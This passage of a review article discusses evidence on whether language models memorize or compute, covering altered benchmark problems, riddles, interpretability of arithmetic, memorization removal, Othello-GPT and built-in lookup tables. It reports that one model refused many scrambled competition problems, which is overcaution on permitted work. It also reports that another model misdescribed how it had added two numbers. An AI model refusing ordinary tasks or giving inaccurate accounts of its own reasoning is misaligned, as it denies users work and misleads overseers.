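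Reversing the problems affected scores differently across models and problem types. On grade-school problems, Gemma 3 27B rose from 95.0% to 96.1%, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model went from 96.6% to 96.5%. Weaker models lost much more, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 52.1% to 41.4% and Mixtral from 57.4% to 42.9%. On problems that mix arithmetic with common sense, even some of the better models did badly. Nemotron-32B, for example, fell from 71.3% to 43.8%. But many models did better on reversed competition problems than on the originals, so reversing a problem sometimes makes it easier.

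The most informative mistakes were those where a model gave the original answer to the reversed problem. In Betty's case, the model would answer $5, which is already given in the reversed question. We would expect this if the model recognized the problem and retrieved its answer. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues think shared training data or memorized answers might explain this, though shared training methods could too.

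Another approach keeps the problem the same but scrambles its text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) did this with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some versions spelled every word backwards, some wrote the text in a zigzag and others mixed two problems together word by word. The prompt explained how to undo the change when the model needed to be told. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two of the smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

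This shows that the best models don't need a problem to look familiar. But the numbers and answers stayed the same, and the problems were from 2024 and 2025, so a model could still have unscrambled the text, recognized the problem and recalled its answer. The drops are equally hard to interpret, because a model may fail to unscramble a problem it could otherwise solve.

The clearest evidence of retrieval comes from riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed 30 such riddles so that they no longer needed a trick. In the new version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

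Nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropping the most and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

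Fascendini and colleagues also checked whether memory was responsible. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models that completed more riddles also solved more of them. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. If the models had worked out each answer from the question, there would be no obvious reason for memorizing the original to make the altered version harder.

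The test may exaggerate the problem in two ways. Asking "How is that possible?" about something ordinary suggests a trick, although most people weren't misled. The models might also have noticed the change if they had been allowed extended reasoning. Stronger models have since replaced all nine, and we can't tell from these scores how often the newer ones make the same mistake.

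## What models store when they do arithmetic and play board games

Researchers look inside a model to determine whether it works from short templates or from a general procedure, because test scores and storage limits can't distinguish the two. They look for values that track something about the problem, then change those values and check whether the answer changes as expected. Changing the values matters because a model can hold information that it doesn't use.

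A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which use thousands of neurons to process the information at each token separately.

### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied short problems such as 226 − 68 in four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It used only numbers that fit in a single token, which for Llama 3 8B means up to 1,000. Capacity limits can't rule out a lookup table for problems this small, because the answers to the roughly 500,000 additions with totals of at most 1,000 take about 5 million bits, while the precision ceiling of Llama 3 8B is 128 billion bits.

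To find which parts of the model matter, the researchers ran it on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved every part's output. They then ran it on 226 − 68, replacing one part's output with the saved one. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the part mattered. A few components of the attention layers copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. These parts alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure. In each of these MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

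Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. About 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000 fit this pattern. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. None of these rules picks out 158 alone, but their effects add up. For example, a number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, so one more rule could settle the answer.

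Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because several rules support each one. In another test, they used only the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons would matter. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy far more than switching off as many others. In Pythia, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions saved early in training.

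They call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorization. Of the four kinds of processing, it is closest to template filling, because each rule covers many problems. When the smaller Llama model got a problem wrong, plenty of rules usually applied, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

The results cover only short problems with one-token answers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model can't easily work digit by digit if it reads 226 as one token, so models that read each digit separately might use another method. They also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognize.

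### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a two-digit sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how these features affected one another and the answer, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

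For 36 + 59, the model works out two things at the same time and then combines them:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for a sum near 92.
2. Other features respond to the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates another for a sum ending in 5.
3. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is closer, the two results together favor 95, which is the model's answer.

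The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but any estimate within 4 of the true sum is close enough, because only one number that near the estimate has the right last digit. This method needs no separate step for carrying the 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already allows for it. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carry.

The Anthropic team tested this account by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to 8, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is not exact.

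The last-digit path uses a small exact lookup table, with the same 100 single-digit sums as the school method. The other path resembles near-match retrieval, since it gets a rough answer from rough inputs. Together they form a short procedure that could handle all 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99 without storing any of them whole. A table of those 10,000 answers would take less than 80,000 bits, so lack of space isn't the reason the model doesn't use one.

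The model uses the same entry for 6 + 9 when nobody has asked it to add. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and so ends at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

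The model can also use a stored sum as an intermediate step. When it is given (4 + 5) × 3 as a line of computer code, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. But other features detect that a multiplication remains, and the model uses the 9 to get 27. The stored sum can be called a retrieved fact, but retrieving it is only one step towards the answer.

This evidence comes from one model and a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even for those it captures only part of what happens. They didn't show that the model can repeat these steps for numbers of any length. Estimation might help explain the errors described earlier with longer numbers. A model that writes the leading digits first has to predict whether the later digits will produce a carry, and a rough estimate is most likely to be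 wrong when a column adds up to 9 or 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes involved those columns, but the tracing doesn't cover that model or sums that long.

### Adding by rotation

An earlier study, by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, found something much closer to a textbook algorithm in a small transformer trained only on modular addition. On this kind of task, networks often memorize first and generalize later. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles, much like hours on a clock. To add 7 hours to 8 o'clock, we can turn the hour hand 240 degrees from 12 to reach 8, then another 210 degrees for the 7 hours. The total is 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, which puts the hand at 3 o'clock.

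The network doesn't need to add the angles directly. It can represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, then use the identity

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*,

along with a similar one for the sine. A table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, but this method needs only the positions of 113 numbers and a way to combine them. It is a general procedure for adding with one modulus, though a network that has learned it for 113 can't use the same positions for another.

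Large language models may do something similar. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that they represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and that they add by a form of the same clock method. The circles include one that repeats every 10 numbers and one that repeats every 100. On the circle of 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. The rotation therefore gives the last digit of the sum, as the entry for 6 + 9 does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

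Researchers disagree about how much of addition this explains. Nikankin and colleagues consider such repeating features only part of a larger collection of rules. The Anthropic team saw a broad resemblance to the clock method, but also found features that don't repeat, such as one for numbers starting with 95. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence for both heuristics and more structured mechanisms, and calls the question open. These accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. In all of them, the model builds the answer from properties of the two numbers instead of looking up the pair.

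### Removing memorized text

If a model uses stored pieces to do arithmetic, damaging its memory should also damage its arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Merullo and colleagues split the weights of some MLP layers into components and estimated how sharply the model's loss would rise if each one changed, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Components that many kinds of text depend on affect this average much more than those that matter for only a few passages. They then removed the components with the smallest effects from three of the model's 32 layers, keeping enough to account for 60% of the total effect.

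Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
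| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as the original, but its accuracy on the rarest kind, the heads of companies, dropped by 78%.

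This fits the idea that arithmetic uses narrow, specialized parts of the model, such as a table of digit sums, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized whole answers. Merullo and colleagues allow for that possibility but also suggest that the removed components could contain a precise mechanism for calculating. Some later descriptions are less careful. For example, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) summarizes the finding as a split between components for reasoning and components for memorized samples, and leaves out arithmetic.

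The high reasoning scores should also be read with some caution. Many logic questions have only a few possible answers, so a damaged model can get them right by luck more easily than it can get an exact sum right. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edit changed the model's answer to "False or not True and False" from wrong to right (False), but the edited model reached that answer by grouping the terms incorrectly and then evaluating "False or not True" as true. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

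The clearest contrast was between recalling facts, where the edited model lost up to a quarter of its ability, and finding them in a text it was given, where it lost almost none. Finding an answer in a new text requires a procedure that works on whatever the text contains, and this procedure apparently depends much less on the removed components than recall does.

### Local rules for Othello

The Othello experiment described earlier showed that a model can play legally in games it has never seen. Li and colleagues also claimed that the model, Othello-GPT, keeps track of the board. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity so that the probes would predict a different board, the model's predicted moves became legal for the edited board.

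*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the original probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves, which weakens the first part of this evidence. Later researchers found that a much simpler linear probe works if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white. Edits based on these probes also change the moves as expected. So the model represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves.

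The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found that the model seems to work out the state of the board using many separate rules, each for a small area. For example, if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4, one rule shifts the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, and when it is wrong, later layers usually correct it.

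The model also uses local rules to choose moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons each detected some group of these patterns almost perfectly, and the neurons specific to a single move in three layers together covered 75% of all the patterns. Switching off one of these neurons usually had a small effect. In the middle layers, it lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the other squares. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the neuron's move by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves.

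These rules are templates, and about a thousand of them can cover an enormous number of games. But each rule applies only to particular squares, so a larger board would need more rules, whereas a person can learn one rule about trapping a line of discs and apply it anywhere.

Commenters on the post questioned whether this means the model lacks an algorithm. When an ordinary program checks for legal moves, the processor also performs a long series of local checks. If a network did them all at once, they might look like a collection of unrelated rules. Following every flip in order can also take up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it is unreasonable to expect a step-by-step method. The model still has to store just as many rules, though, because a short description that could generate them all saves no space unless the network uses it.

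The model's knowledge of the board is also uneven. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that this knowledge is fragile, especially for different boards with the same legal moves. Training rewards the model only for predicting the next move, so it does less to make the model distinguish such boards. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the model's prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but 98.67% after a player had to pass, which the list of moves doesn't mark. Othello-GPT therefore has a model of the game in the sense that it tracks the board and uses what it tracks, but it goes too far to say that it has learned the rules in a compact form that would work on any board.

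Networks can learn more than local rules from board games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero represents good moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This looks more like part of a search procedure than a response to a familiar pattern. We can infer little from this result about how a general language model plays.

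### A model with a lookup table built in

Some developers now give models a real lookup table. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe one called Engram, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that ordinary transformers waste computation on recognizing fixed phrases. For example, a model may need six layers to go from representing "Wales" as a country to representing "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a person.

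Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each point in the text. For each sequence, eight formulas each calculate one address in a set of tables, and the model retrieves the list of numbers stored there. A gate then compares the retrieved numbers with the model's current internal state and multiplies the retrieved numbers by a value between 0 and 1. If they don't suit the context, the value is close to 0 and they have little effect.

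This lookup table is not quite exact, because many sequences have to share addresses. The vocabulary has about 100,000 entries after merging variants such as capital and lower-case forms, which allows about 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, but the table in the main experiment has only 5.7 billion parameters. Using several formulas helps, because two sequences that share an address under one formula will usually have different addresses under the others.

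Cheng and colleagues then tested how much of a model to give to the table. A mixture-of-experts model leaves some of its parameters idle for each token, and they divided these between extra experts and the table, keeping the total size and amount of computation the same. Giving the table 20% to 25% of these parameters worked best. With about 60%, the model was no better than one without a table, and a larger share made it worse. Even the best split improved the model only slightly, lowering the loss from 1.725 to 1.711 in the larger of two tests.

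They also trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters, one with the table and one without. The table raised scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 48.8% to 50.7%. It helped more on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, raising the score from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer need to assemble common phrases. The fifth layer of the model with the table was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

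Switching the table off after training left 29% of the original performance on TriviaQA, but 93% on one reading comprehension test. The model had learned to rely on the table, so this is a harsher test than training without it from the start. The result still agrees with the OLMo-2 finding that recalling a fact and locating one in a text depend on different parts of a model.

The best split describes how to divide spare parameters in one design. It doesn't show that a quarter of what language models do is lookup, and the experts can store facts too. The models got worse when the table took too large a share, which suggests that lookup is useful for fixed phrases but a poor substitute for computation.

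Other developers have had mixed results. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek included Engram in its V4.1-Flash model, and *NGM* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar table. But *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that barely used theirs by the end of training. The gates had almost closed, and the table changed the models' internal state by less than 0.85%. The developers removed it before release, which cut the larger model from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes. According to the developers, the first two layers already combined neighboring tokens, so the table added more noise than information.
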